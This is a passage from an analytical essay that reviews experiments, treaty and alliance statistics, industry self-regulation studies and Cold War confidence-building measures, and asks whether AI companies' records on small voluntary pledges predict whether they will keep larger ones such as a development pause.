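To test whether the order of events matters, an experimenter has to give similar people different sequences that end at the same stakes. Nikolov and three co-authors ran such an experiment in Beijing in July 2010 with 256 people, mostly students, in groups of four (Nikolov, 2015, *One Step at a Time*).

In each period, every player in a group of four had 20 points and contributed either a fixed stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back twice the stake. If anyone held back, the contributors lost their stakes. Nobody could profit by holding back while the others contributed, so the main reason to hold back was fear that somebody else would. From the seventh period all groups faced the same high stake, which was 14 points in most sessions, but they had reached it in different ways.

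| Stake in periods 1 to 6 | Groups in which all four contributed in period 7 | The same in period 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 throughout | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| 2 throughout | 6 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Rising from 2 to 12 in steps of 2 | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

During the first six periods, the groups that stayed at 2 and the groups that climbed slowly both succeeded about 70% of the time. But fewer than half of the successful groups kept succeeding after the jump from 2 to 14, while more than 90% did after each small step. Success at easier levels predicted success at the next level only when the next level was close.

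Each row has 18 groups, so the evidence is not overwhelming. Averaged over the last six periods, the advantage of climbing slowly over starting at 14 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but its advantage over the sudden jump is less certain (p = 0.06). Nikolov registered the study in October 2015, five years after the sessions, so the registration does not show that the team had chosen its analysis in advance.

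The jump also affected groups much more than individuals. Individual contributions fell by about 15 percentage points, but the share of successful groups fell by about 40 points, because a group failed if even one player didn't contribute. If each of four players contributes with an independent probability of 0.9, all four contribute 66% of the time, but only 32% of the time if that probability drops to 0.75. An agreement to pause AI development that works only if every leading developer joins would be similarly fragile, even if each developer were fairly dependable.

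In the second part of the Beijing experiment, which bears on the spread version, the experimenters shuffled everyone into new groups, all playing for the high stake. People whose stakes had risen slowly, and who had therefore usually seen cooperation succeed, were 12 percentage points more likely than the others to contribute at first. They became less willing when their new partners didn't contribute. So people carry expectations from one set of partners to another but revise them quickly. Players couldn't punish each other, so the experiment can't show whether a penalty for the first failure would have kept expectations high.

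Nobody could gain by cheating in the Beijing game, so it left out opportunists. When they are present, starting small can reduce cooperation. Kartal and colleagues compared their game with an all-or-nothing version in which senders could offer only high trust or none. They scored each pair from 0, if the sender never trusted, to 1, if both always cooperated fully. In the baseline, pairs scored 0.33 when senders could build up slowly and 0.46 when they could not. Starting small helped in one of the four comparisons, raising the score from 0.01 to 0.13. In that comparison, the experimenters had programmed three of the eight receivers always to betray, and successful trust paid senders little. In the remaining two comparisons, the difference could easily have been chance.

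Part of the reason is that the pair earns less while testing lasts. But receivers who were shown high trust also tended to return it more often in the all-or-nothing game. Kartal and colleagues suggest that being tested may signal distrust and make people less willing to behave well, or that people learn to think more strategically in the slower game. If distrust is the reason, years of small AI pledges under suspicious scrutiny could make some developers less willing to cooperate, though a student's annoyance in an experiment is weak evidence of how a company would set policy.

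Players in Wisconsin and Beijing had no say over the stakes. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) repeated the Wisconsin game but let both players propose how to divide the money between the stages, and a computer picked one of the two proposals. In the main comparison, the share of the 44 new players who favoured putting more money in the second stage rose from 36% at the beginning to 54% by the end. The best division was about the same as before, with a little over 60% of the money in the second stage. In the last ten rounds, pairs earned about 10% more than pairs under random divisions. When the division was fairly even, they earned 19% more than earlier pairs given similar divisions by the computer.

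The proposals themselves may have carried information. In the last ten rounds, some players had proposed a fairly even division and could see that their partner had proposed a different but also fairly even one. These players were 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate at first than players whose partner clearly wanted something else. But over all 20 rounds the difference was close to zero, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this result. If the effect is real, the promises an AI company volunteers could be more informative than whether it keeps the ones governments ask for.

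### Small breaches and larger ones

None of these games involved a rule that somebody broke. Psychologists have studied that more directly, and their results conflict.

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), Gino and Bazerman studied how people respond to cheating they are supposed to catch. Across four laboratory studies, participants were less likely to criticize someone whose behavior worsened gradually than someone whose behavior worsened all at once. This suggests that an AI company could meet less resistance by loosening its safety rules over several revisions than by dropping them in one go. But the researchers fixed the pattern of cheating, so the studies show only what watchdogs accept and cannot show that tolerance makes anyone cheat more.

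The 2009 paper also warrants some caution. According to The Atlantic, an internal Harvard report concluded that Francesca Gino committed research misconduct in four papers, which she denies. This paper is not one of the four, and it has a page on Many Co-Authors, where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data for each study. A replication by an unconnected team would be better evidence of whether the finding holds than either of these facts.

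David Welsh and colleagues reported in 2015 that people cheated more when the rewards for cheating grew gradually than when a large reward appeared suddenly, apparently because each small step made the next easier to excuse. In 2016, Neil Garrett and colleagues had people advise a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies, sometimes with an incentive to mislead. When lying benefited the adviser, the lies tended to grow over the session. Brain scans of some participants showed a weakening response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The more this response weakened, the more the next lie grew.

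One of Garrett's co-authors, Dan Ariely, has also faced questions about other work. Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an academic scandal* describes substantial evidence of fraud in two studies behind a 2012 article by Gino, Ariely and others, and reports that Gino and Ariely both deny wrongdoing. The penny-jar experiment was not part of that article.

In four experiments published in 2017, Nils Köbis and colleagues found evidence against a slippery slope in bribery. Some participants could offer a severe bribe straight away, while others could do so only after smaller corrupt acts. The first group was more likely to offer the severe bribe, even though the payoffs were the same. One explanation is that people can excuse a single large wrong as an exception, whereas a gradual route requires several decisions to do wrong, each of which is a chance to stop.

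These findings need not contradict each other. Welsh and colleagues raised the reward along with the opportunity, and Garrett's participants could lie a little more each time without facing a distinct new choice. Köbis and colleagues made the severe act visibly different from the minor ones. By that reasoning, violations are more likely to escalate gradually when a company can keep a promise to varying degrees, such as a promise to test a model thoroughly, than when breaking the promise means crossing an obvious line, such as releasing a model it had promised to withhold.

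The larger problem for the license version is that none of these experiments compared punished breaches with unpunished ones. People who lie more over time without being caught may be learning that lying is safe, or they may be getting used to lying. A penalty would probably stop the first process but might not reverse the second.

### Rules in one game, conduct in another

Research on spillovers comes closer to varying enforcement. In a 2016 study, Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand first had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some played games that usually lasted long enough to make cooperation worthwhile, because a partner could retaliate against a defector, while others played games that were usually too short for that. Everyone then played one-off games with strangers, where nobody could retaliate later. People from the longer games were more generous, more trusting and more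 willing to punish selfishness in others.

Both groups knew they faced identical payoffs in the one-off games, so under the incentives view, in which only present costs and benefits matter, their earlier experience should have made no difference. The effect of that experience was strongest among people who relied on rules of thumb, which suggests that they had formed a habit and kept to it after the reason for it had gone.

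Florian Engl, Arno Riedl and Roberto Weber (2021) asked whether the same happens when a rule covers only part of what a group does. Each group played two identical games side by side, and members could contribute to a shared fund in each. In some groups, an institution enforced contributions in one of the games. People in those groups generally gave more in the unregulated game too, with an increase as large as 30 to 40% of the effect in the regulated game. They also became more optimistic about what others would give, even strangers.

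Both experiments support the critics' belief that enforcing one promise can improve behavior where no enforcement exists. They support less directly the critics' fear that a broken rule makes behavior elsewhere worse than having no rule would, because the benefits of a working rule don't establish that harm. The comparison with having no rule matters for voluntary AI pledges, because a government unwilling to enforce a pledge could choose not to ask for one.

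The spillovers also occurred within a single session, between very similar games. Downs and Jones argued that states have separate reputations for separate kinds of agreement, and these experiments don't rule that out. A company's habit of filing honest test reports might carry over to other reports more easily than to a decision about halting a training run.

### From students to companies and states

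The sums in these experiments were small. Participants in Beijing earned about $3 each, enough for a day or two of campus meals. Wisconsin students earned between $7 and $24, and participants in Vienna and Konstanz earned about €33 on average. Andreoni and Samuelson paid two cents a point in some sessions and six cents in others, and found no significant difference in behavior. That is mildly reassuring about small payoffs, but it covers only a narrow range.

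The increase in stakes is probably a bigger problem than their absolute size. The largest increase was ninefold in Wisconsin and sevenfold in Beijing, whereas going from publishing a safety report to halting a major training run raises the stakes perhaps a thousandfold or more. Since a sevenfold increase was enough to make most of the successful groups in Beijing fail, there is little reason to expect a developer that has published its reports to keep complying after a far bigger one.

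Players also cooperated less as they gained experience. In the Wisconsin experiment, cooperation averaged 44% in the first stage and 20% in the second over all 20 rounds, but only 35% and 11% over the last ten. Governments and large companies employ lawyers and strategists to think about such situations, so they may behave more like the practised players than the beginners. But the students were anonymous and soon parted for good, whereas a company that breaks a promise still has to face its staff, its customers and the same regulators the following year, which should make it more careful.

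Findings about individuals may also not apply to companies. A company has no obvious counterpart to the amygdala, and it can replace people who have grown used to cutting corners. It can also spread a decision across so many people that nobody feels responsible. Laboratory findings about what players expect from one another probably transfer better than findings about guilt or habit, since executives and ministers must also guess whether their rivals will cooperate.

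The experiments are useful for disproving general claims. If students will build up a good record over a few minutes in order to betray a partner for a few extra points, then a good record on easy promises cannot by itself show that an actor is trustworthy. But no experiment with students could show how many AI companies would keep a pause commitment, and the finding that 24% of receivers in one experiment returned high trust is almost no help in estimating that number.

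## Statistical studies of treaties, alliances and industry self-regulation

Treaties, alliances and industry programs contain promises about wars, currencies and toxic waste, so studying them avoids one weakness of laboratory experiments, in which only a few dollars are at stake. With hundreds of cases, researchers can also compare actors that faced similar pressures. But states and companies chose which promises to make, so it is hard to tell how much the promises changed their behavior.

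von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares the problem to a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If mostly sick people take it, comparing their health with everyone else's reveals little about whether it works. Treaties have the opposite problem, since they tend to attract the healthy, meaning states that already intended to comply or, as Downs and colleagues argued, had to change very little.

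Why signers comply matters even to someone who only wants to predict their behavior, because circumstances can change. If compliance comes to be against a state's interests, a state that feels bound by its promise should still try to keep it, while one that complied because it suited its interests will probably stop.

### A promise about foreign currency

The clearest argument over this problem concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. A government that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promises not to restrict payments for ordinary dealings with foreigners. If a local company owes money to a foreign supplier, for example, the authorities should make the foreign currency available. Members can put off accepting the article indefinitely, but they can't withdraw once they have. The promise is easy to keep in good years but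 expensive in a crisis, when a government wants to hold on to its foreign currency.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, followed 133 members of the International Monetary Fund from 1967 to 1997, some of which had signed a commitment not to restrict payments. The Fund seldom punished breaches in that period, partly because members that voted for a penalty might later have faced one themselves. Even so, signers restricted payments in only 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that had not signed. After Simmons controlled for economic conditions, such as growth and swings in trade prices, the estimated chance of restricting payments was 87% for a country that had not signed and 69% for a similar country that had. The gap was widest, at about 27 points, two years after a country had lifted its restrictions, and it had almost vanished by the sixth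 year. Simmons concluded that signing puts a government's reputation with investors at stake, so it tries harder to keep payments open.

Using the same data, von Stein found that much of the improvement came before countries signed. Among countries that eventually signed, the share restricting payments fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signing. The Fund usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Even countries many years from signing restricted payments less often than countries that never signed.

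Some of the reasons for this, such as a government's political will, are not in any dataset. To allow for them, von Stein modeled signing and restricting payments together and estimated the correlation between the parts of each decision that measured conditions did not explain. If countries that were more willing to sign than those conditions predicted were also less likely to restrict payments than predicted, some unmeasured factor probably influenced both decisions. Among signers, the correlation was −0.53. After von Stein allowed for it, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

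Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select well-behaved states and restrain them. A government might lift restrictions early because it plans to sign, and then part of the earlier improvement would be an effect of the treaty. They also reran von Stein's model without the correction for hidden factors. The estimated effects in the first two years were 14 and 16 points without the correction, and 10 and 13 points with it. So most of the difference between von Stein's result and the original one came from other choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restrictions.

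Simmons and Hopkins preferred to compare pairs of similar countries. They looked at 66 countries in the years around signing and matched between 42 and 47 of them with a non-signer that had a similar economy and the same recent record of restrictions. In the year after signing, the signers were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 43 points. The method also works only if no important hidden difference remains within the pairs, which von Stein doubted.

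| Comparison | How much less often signers restricted payments |
|---|---|
| Raw difference | 50 points |
| Simmons, allowing for economic conditions | 18 points overall, 27 at most |
| von Stein, allowing for hidden factors as well | 13 points in the first year after lifting restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, comparing similar pairs | 24 points in the year after signing |

Signing therefore probably restrained governments for a year or two, which counts against a strict incentives view. But well over half of the raw difference seems to come from which countries signed and what conditions they faced. This supports the signal version, because countries that had behaved well before signing mostly continued to do so. That pattern, however, depended on the Fund holding back countries that were not ready. Neither the White House nor the Seoul pledges required an AI company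 to show a record of compliance first, so signing them is weaker evidence about a company than accepting Article VIII was about a country.

In von Stein's estimates, signers that restricted payments one year were also far more likely to do so the next. The license version predicts this, since the Fund left most breaches unpunished. But an unreliable government would also breach repeatedly, and so might one in a currency crisis that lasted for years. The data cannot separate these explanations because they include no group of punished breaches for comparison.

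### Breaches among neighbours

The same study offers the best statistical support for the idea that behavior spreads from one party to others. Among signers between 1982 and 1995, Simmons found that breaches clustered by region. A country's estimated chance of a breach was 62 percentage points higher in a region where breaches were one standard deviation above average than in one where they were one standard deviation below, the largest effect of any factor in the model. Good behavior seemed to spread too. When the share of a region's countries that had accepted Article VIII rose by 10 percentage points, the others accepted it at a rate about 31% higher.

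Simmons's explanation is that investors can't easily punish many countries at once and may take widespread breaches as a sign of hard times rather than bad faith, so each further breach would be less likely to be punished. But neighbours often go through hard times together, as much of Latin America did in the 1980s. Simmons controlled for trade and interest-rate shocks, but probably couldn't control for everything neighbours had in common. The figures also don't show which country breached first.

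A country's respect for law at home also predicted whether it would keep this international commitment. Countries that scored high on strong courts and orderly political institutions were an estimated 45 percentage points less likely to breach than those that scored low. Democracy by itself made no clear difference. The link with domestic law is some evidence against the view that a reputation in one area doesn't carry over to others, since respect for domestic law seems to have extended to an international obligation. However, both involved protecting property and contracts, so they were fairly similar.

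### A treaty with higher stakes

Giving up nuclear weapons is a much larger promise than keeping payments open. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) asked whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained its members or merely attracted states that did not want the bomb. They estimated each state's general willingness to make international commitments from its record of joining other treaties, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

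If that is right, a promise can influence behavior even when the stakes are very high. But a state's readiness to join treaties is an imperfect measure of how much it wants a bomb, and states conceal weapons programs. The treaty was also backed by inspections and the threat of serious penalties, so its success is weak evidence about unenforced pledges. And because the comparison is between members and non-members, it can't show whether the members that were careless about small obligations were the ones that later sought weapons.

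### Allies in wartime

Alliances are a closer test of behavior under pressure, because honouring one can mean going to war. Earlier research suggested that allies joined their partners' wars only about 25% of the time. Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues questioned that figure in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), because many alliance treaties apply only in specified circumstances. They found that states kept their promises about 75% of the time in wars that met the treaty's terms.

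Even the 75% figure may understate how reliable allies are. Attackers have reason to pick targets whose allies look likely to desert them, so the alliances tested in war are probably less reliable than the rest. But leaders avoid promising to fight wars they don't intend to fight, so the promises themselves can't account for all of the 75%.

*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) examines when states broke their alliance commitments in wars from 1816 to 1944. According to the summary in *Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi, 2009), states were more likely to abandon an ally if their power or their system of domestic policymaking had changed since they signed the alliance. Major powers and non-democracies also broke their commitments more often, perhaps because others found it harder to punish them.

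Kimball and Alatassi describe later work that measured the effects of these changes. Leeds and Burcu Savun studied alliances between two states from 1816 to 1989, including those that ended in peacetime. The yearly risk that one side would break the alliance for its own advantage rose by 152% when a member's military power changed, by 128% when a member formed a new alliance with an outsider, and by 77% when a member's domestic political institutions changed. In another study, of alliances from 1919 to 2001, the risk nearly quadrupled in non-democracies when a new leader with a different base of support took over, but a comparable change had no visible effect in democracies.

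These results mostly favour the incentives view, because changes since a promise was made helped predict whether a state would keep it. An outsider judging an AI company's old pledge should therefore ask whether its rivals have caught up or different people now run it, as well as whether it has published its reports on time. But the researchers did not compare such changes with each state's record on smaller promises, so that record may still help predict whether a state keeps larger ones.

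### What a broken alliance costs

If a breach reveals something about a state, potential partners should become more cautious. In *The Costs of Reneging*, Gibler (2008) found that states whose leaders had violated earlier alliances were less likely to form new ones, and that their records also affected their involvement in disputes. Mark Crescenzi and three colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), using alliances from 1816 to 2000 and allowing the effect of a violation to fade with time.

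Kimball and Alatassi thought the penalty was mild. They looked at 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950, 18 of which had been responsible for a violation. After 1949, 17 of the 18 violators found new allies, compared with 31 of the 42 other states. Kimball and Alatassi took this as evidence against Gibler, but it is a weak test. Major powers break alliances more often and are also attractive allies. The test could also miss a large penalty because it covers such a long period. If a violation cut a state's chance of forming an alliance in any given year from 10% to 5%, the state would still have a 92% chance of finding at least one ally in 50 years.

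Partners can also protect themselves without refusing to deal with a violator. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (Narang and LeVeck, 2019) examined alliances from 1919 to 2001. Unreliable states tended to be in alliances with several members, where one desertion would do less damage, and states with unreliable partners formed more alliances as insurance. The paper also cites work by Michaela Mattes, who found that partners of past violators wrote more precise treaties and built closer military institutions into them.

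So governments act as though the signal version were true, at least for serious breaches. These studies measure how partners responded, not whether the violator went on to break its next promise, so they don't show whether governments are right. Partners became choosier and took precautions, but there is little support for the fear that breaches put states off agreements altogether. The same caution could be a sensible response to an AI company with a poor record.

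### Backing down

An enforcer that tolerates a breach resembles a state that backs down when another challenges it. Scholars have argued for decades over whether backing down invites more challenges. If it does, this would support both the license and spread versions.

Two well-known sceptics, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press, worked mainly from historical records of crises. Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) examined the crises before the First World War and argued that when a rival gives way, leaders tend to blame its circumstances and seldom conclude that it lacks resolve. Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) looked at German views of Britain and France before the Second World War, and at American and British views of the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. He found that leaders judged threats by the other side's power and by what it had at stake,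 and gave little weight to whether it had carried out earlier threats. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly let his deadlines over Berlin pass, yet Western governments continued to take his threats seriously. An earlier statistical study by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, of 54 attempts to deter an attack on an ally, also found that the defender's past behavior made no difference to the outcome.

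Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, argued that the sceptics missed much of the effect of reputation by looking at records of crises. Governments usually don't challenge a state they believe is resolute, so much of the effect comes before a crisis begins. Using statistics on disputes between states, they found that states that had backed down in the past were more likely to face new challenges.

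The two findings are compatible. A government might look for weak targets when deciding whom to challenge, then focus on troops and interests once a crisis has begun. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo probably have the better evidence on whether tolerance encourages challenges, since they studied the decision to start one. But states that back down may also be weak in ways that statistics miss, and rivals could be responding to that weakness rather than to the backing down. Their study also concerned military threats, and a regulator that overlooks a late safety report concedes much less than a state that yields in a dispute that could lead to war.

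### Companies that promise to regulate themselves

Industry programs are closer to the AI pledges because companies write the promises themselves and usually want to avoid stricter laws. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the chemical industry created the Responsible Care program. The main American trade association required its members to promise to follow codes on safety and pollution. In its early years, the program had no outside audits and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

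Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996, and compared members with other chemical companies, allowing for size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the program began, members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members.

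A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that joining raised toxicity-weighted pollution from a company's plants by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the program. A plausible explanation is that membership protected companies from some public criticism and so reduced the pressure to improve. This seems more likely than the pledge itself making them careless.

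Joining Responsible Care was therefore almost the opposite of accepting Article VIII. The Fund kept unprepared countries out, whereas the trade association let in companies with poor records, which had the most to gain from sharing a good name. An unenforced pledge that anyone can sign may attract the actors that most need to protect their reputations. However, the studies don't show whether one member's neglect encouraged another's. They also can't test the license version, because they have no comparison group of members punished for similar lapses.

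In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a federal policy that reduced penalties for companies that found and reported their own violations. They were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the sites had made the commitment without being explicitly threatened. Sites with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

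The last result comes closest in this research to directly supporting the signal version among companies. Among companies that had all made the same new promise, past conduct predicted which ones would keep it. This doesn't show that the managers' character was responsible, since a poor record may reflect old equipment or a lack of trained staff. The cause might not matter for prediction, but it would matter for choosing a remedy, because fines can't give a factory skills it lacks. The finding on supervision also suggests a practical way to combine the rival views. A government could use a company's record to decide whether to inspect it, and use inspections to change what the company stands to gain by cheating.

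### The missing comparison between small and large breaches

None of these studies tests whether a small breach leads to a larger one. That would require measuring the size of each breach, and most of the data record only whether one occurred. In the Article VIII data, a country that briefly rationed currency and one that kept tight controls for a year both count as having restrictions. Short and Toffel come closer by comparing past violations with a later promise, but that promise also concerned routine environmental compliance and was not obviously much harder to keep.

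Alliance records could support a better test. Of the 66 violated alliances that Kimball and Alatassi counted, only 15 broke down during a war. A researcher could ask whether states that had broken lesser obligations in peacetime were more likely to desert an ally in wartime, and whether their partners' response to the first breach made a difference. The answer would still depend on why those partners responded to the breach or ignored it.

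## Confidence-building measures and the arms treaties that followed

The statistical studies could not follow one government from a small promise to a much larger one, but we can do this with the Soviet Union in the late Cold War. In 1975 it promised to tell other states about its large military exercises. It later broke that promise, and other states noticed but did not penalize it. By the end of 1990 it had agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and give up thousands of tanks.

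### Notice of exercises

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) ended with the Helsinki *Final Act* (1975), in which 35 states promised to give 21 days' notice of any exercise with more than 25,000 troops. The notice was to include the exercise's area, its purpose, and the type and number of forces. The Soviet Union had to report only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. States also promised to invite observers, but each host decided whom to invite and on what conditions. The measures rested on "a voluntary basis" and included no inspections.

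Neither superpower was enthusiastic about the measures, and Darilek (1998) credits neutral and nonaligned European states with pushing them through. The Soviet Union bargained hard to keep them small, proposing five days' notice when others proposed 60. The US State Department's *Background Paper on Soviet CBM Policy* (1977), a formerly secret assessment, argues that Soviet leaders cut their military out of the last days of the talks because they wanted to finish. The military then stalled for about six months.

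The Soviet defence ministry gave the first notice exactly 21 days before an exercise named Kavkaz. It called in foreign attachés on Sunday 4 January 1976, rather than on the previous working day, and put the number of troops at "about 25,000". A second exercise, Sever, followed in June on much the same terms. At Kavkaz, Soviet officers treated the observers politely but showed them little of military interest.

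The American analysts suspected that both exercises involved well under 25,000 troops, in which case the Soviet Union need not have announced them. They thought it was building a good record for the next CSCE meeting, in Belgrade, where it could argue that the measures were working and needed no strengthening. If the analysts were right, the Soviet Union announced the exercises to avoid making a bigger promise, unlike Sobel's opportunist, which keeps small promises so that others will trust it with something bigger.

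Western governments looked for loopholes too. Unredacted (2014), the blog of a research group called the National Security Archive, describes American cables about Reforger, a regular exercise that brought troops to Europe. Officials thought they could avoid giving notice by calling it a "movement", because the Final Act left notice of movements to each state's discretion. The United States probably gave no notice in 1983 either, according to the blog, but this is an inference made without documents from that year. In the weeks after Helsinki, at least, NATO members had announced two major exercises and several others too small to require notice.

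### Zapad-81

The Soviet Union held a very large military exercise, Zapad-81, from 4 to 12 September 1981 in the Baltic Sea and the military districts next to Poland. Solidarity, the Polish trade union then challenging communist rule, opened its first national congress on 5 September.

The Soviet Union gave notice on 14 August, again exactly 21 days ahead. But NATO complained in its *Report on the Implementation of the Final Act of the CSCE* (1981) that the notice included neither troop numbers nor types of unit, and that Western diplomats who asked for these details in Moscow did not get them. A British minister told Parliament that Soviet newspapers had suggested a figure of about 100,000 troops and that Moscow had invited no observers (Hansard, 1982).

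Omitting the numbers clearly broke the Final Act, but failing to invite observers is harder to call a breach because invitations were voluntary. The omission also hid little if Soviet newspapers were already printing a figure. But the Soviet Union had been careful to comply for two routine exercises and became evasive about one that could frighten a neighbour. Its record from 1976 would have been a poor guide to its conduct in 1981, as the incentives view predicts.

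Western governments protested but did not retaliate. In a report to Congress, President Reagan found that the notice violated a Soviet political commitment and said the United States was still carrying out its own (Reagan Library, 1984). Zapad-81 was therefore a tolerated violation, which on the license version should have led to worse ones. But according to Hansard (1984), the Soviet Union announced on 6 June 1984 that an exercise of 60,000 troops would begin on 28 June. It again invited no observers, but it gave the troop number and met the notice deadline. Perhaps the public criticism had some effect, or perhaps Moscow had nothing to gain by being vague that time.

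The breach did not spoil larger negotiations, perhaps partly because Western governments had never expected much from the promise. According to an internal NATO paper, the allies had always distinguished the Helsinki measures from arms control proper.

### What changed at Stockholm

In January 1984, negotiators from the same 35 states met in Stockholm to work out something stronger. They finished in September 1986.

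| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days, plus a calendar for the coming year |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from the frontier | Everything west of the Urals |
| Observers | At the host's discretion | Every state may send two if 17,000 troops take part |
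| Inspections | None | Up to three a year, with no right to refuse |

The 17,000 figure comes from Robert Barry, the chief American negotiator. One online copy of the agreement has 7,000, which is almost certainly a typing error, because land exercises of that size did not require notice.

Inspections were the main novelty in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986). A state that doubted another's compliance could ask to inspect a specific area. The other state had to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. Up to four inspectors could then spend 48 hours examining the area, on the ground or from the air, and the host could not delay them by disputing their reasons. The document also required much earlier notice of very large exercises. A state would have had to announce another exercise the size of Zapad-81 more than thirteen months ahead.

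Weak compliance with the first agreement did not prevent a second, more demanding one. In December 1985 Reagan told Congress that there was "a pattern of Soviet noncompliance", and the list of broken agreements, quoted in the US State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, included the Helsinki Final Act. Nine months later his government joined the Soviet Union in adopting the Stockholm Document.

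It is less clear whether the violations led negotiators to demand inspections. The American government did connect the two. Reagan's 1984 report called for effective verification in new agreements, and Reagan (1985) wrote to Margaret Thatcher that allied agreement about Soviet violations would help to obtain it. But France had proposed the conference in 1978, three years before Zapad-81. *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, Kosaka's study based on British, French and American archives, shows that Western European governments wanted verifiable measures throughout the 1980 to 1983 talks that set the conference's terms. Zapad-81 probably strengthened an existing demand for verification.

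In an account of the final months, Kosaka gives Mikhail Gorbachev much of the credit for the inspections. By the summer of 1986, several Western governments were ready to give them up. British officials had drafted concessions on inspections, and West Germany proposed stronger rules for observers as a substitute. Gorbachev's negotiator, Oleg Grinevski, favoured accepting inspections, while the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, opposed them. Gorbachev backed Grinevski at a Politburo meeting on 26 June. In late August, Akhromeyev went to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspections.

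The Soviet military saw observers as spies in 1975 and was still resisting inspections in 1986, but by then the country's leader was willing to overrule it. If the Soviet Union had had the same record of violations but a different leader, the West might well have settled for an agreement without inspections.

### From inspections to treaties

About ten days after the conference ended, Barry testified to a commission of the US Congress that the new inspections were a trial that would help in designing a model for the "much more demanding task" of monitoring arms reductions. The commission's chairman, Senator Alfonse D'Amato, doubted that a government which systematically violated its own citizens' rights would respect security agreements (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, 1986).

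D'Amato was using the signal version, which led him to the wrong conclusion about the next few years. In late August 1987, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, the first inspection under the new rules. That December the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which allowed far more intrusive inspections, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. In November 1990, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty that limited tanks, artillery and other conventional weapons in Europe and also provided for inspections.

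Kosaka argues that Stockholm prepared the way for these treaties, and the order of events fits. But the missile talks had begun in 1981, and the missile treaty was signed only about three months after the visit to Minsk. The negotiators can't have learned much from a single inspection. Gorbachev's wish for better relations more likely produced both the inspections and the treaties.

Even so, Soviet compliance in 1987 was stronger evidence than Soviet compliance in 1976. Announcing Kavkaz had required very little of the Soviet military. Letting foreign officers inspect troops at short notice meant giving up some of the secrecy it had defended for years, and a government with no interest in arms reductions would have been less willing to order that. Barry also expected that if inspectors proved a violation, the other states would consider their own obligations suspended, so a breach would now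 have had consequences.

Moscow's early compliance did not last. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, reviews 35 years of American assessments and finds that Moscow complied better when relations with Washington were good than when they were hostile. Ford was then a senior State Department official with an interest in blaming Russia, but the rise and fall he describes fits the dates of the agreements. The Stockholm Document had exempted exercises from advance notice if the troops themselves did not know about them beforehand, and later agreements kept the exemption. By the 2010s, Russia was avoiding notice of exercises with as many as 100,000 troops by calling them "snap" exercises of this kind.

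Russia had by then also breached the missile treaty, so its poor conduct on small promises did accompany at least one large breach. But Ford notes that American reports consistently found Russia in compliance with New START. Russia's poor record on exercise notices would therefore have correctly predicted its conduct under one nuclear treaty but not the other.

### The two navies

The superpowers had begun with modest rules at sea before Helsinki. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. The American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations and to avoid simulating attacks, for example by aiming guns at the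 other side's ships.

The agreement contained no penalties, but a captain who harassed the other navy could expect the same treatment in return, often soon. If a captain broke the rules, the other navy complained through its naval attaché, and the two sides went over the case again at an annual meeting. Naval officers led these meetings and kept the proceedings out of the newspapers, so neither side had to defend itself in public.

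The meetings continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. In 1985, after a Soviet sentry had killed an American officer in East Germany, the United States cut back the social events around that year's meeting and the Soviet Union postponed its visit. The meetings later resumed.

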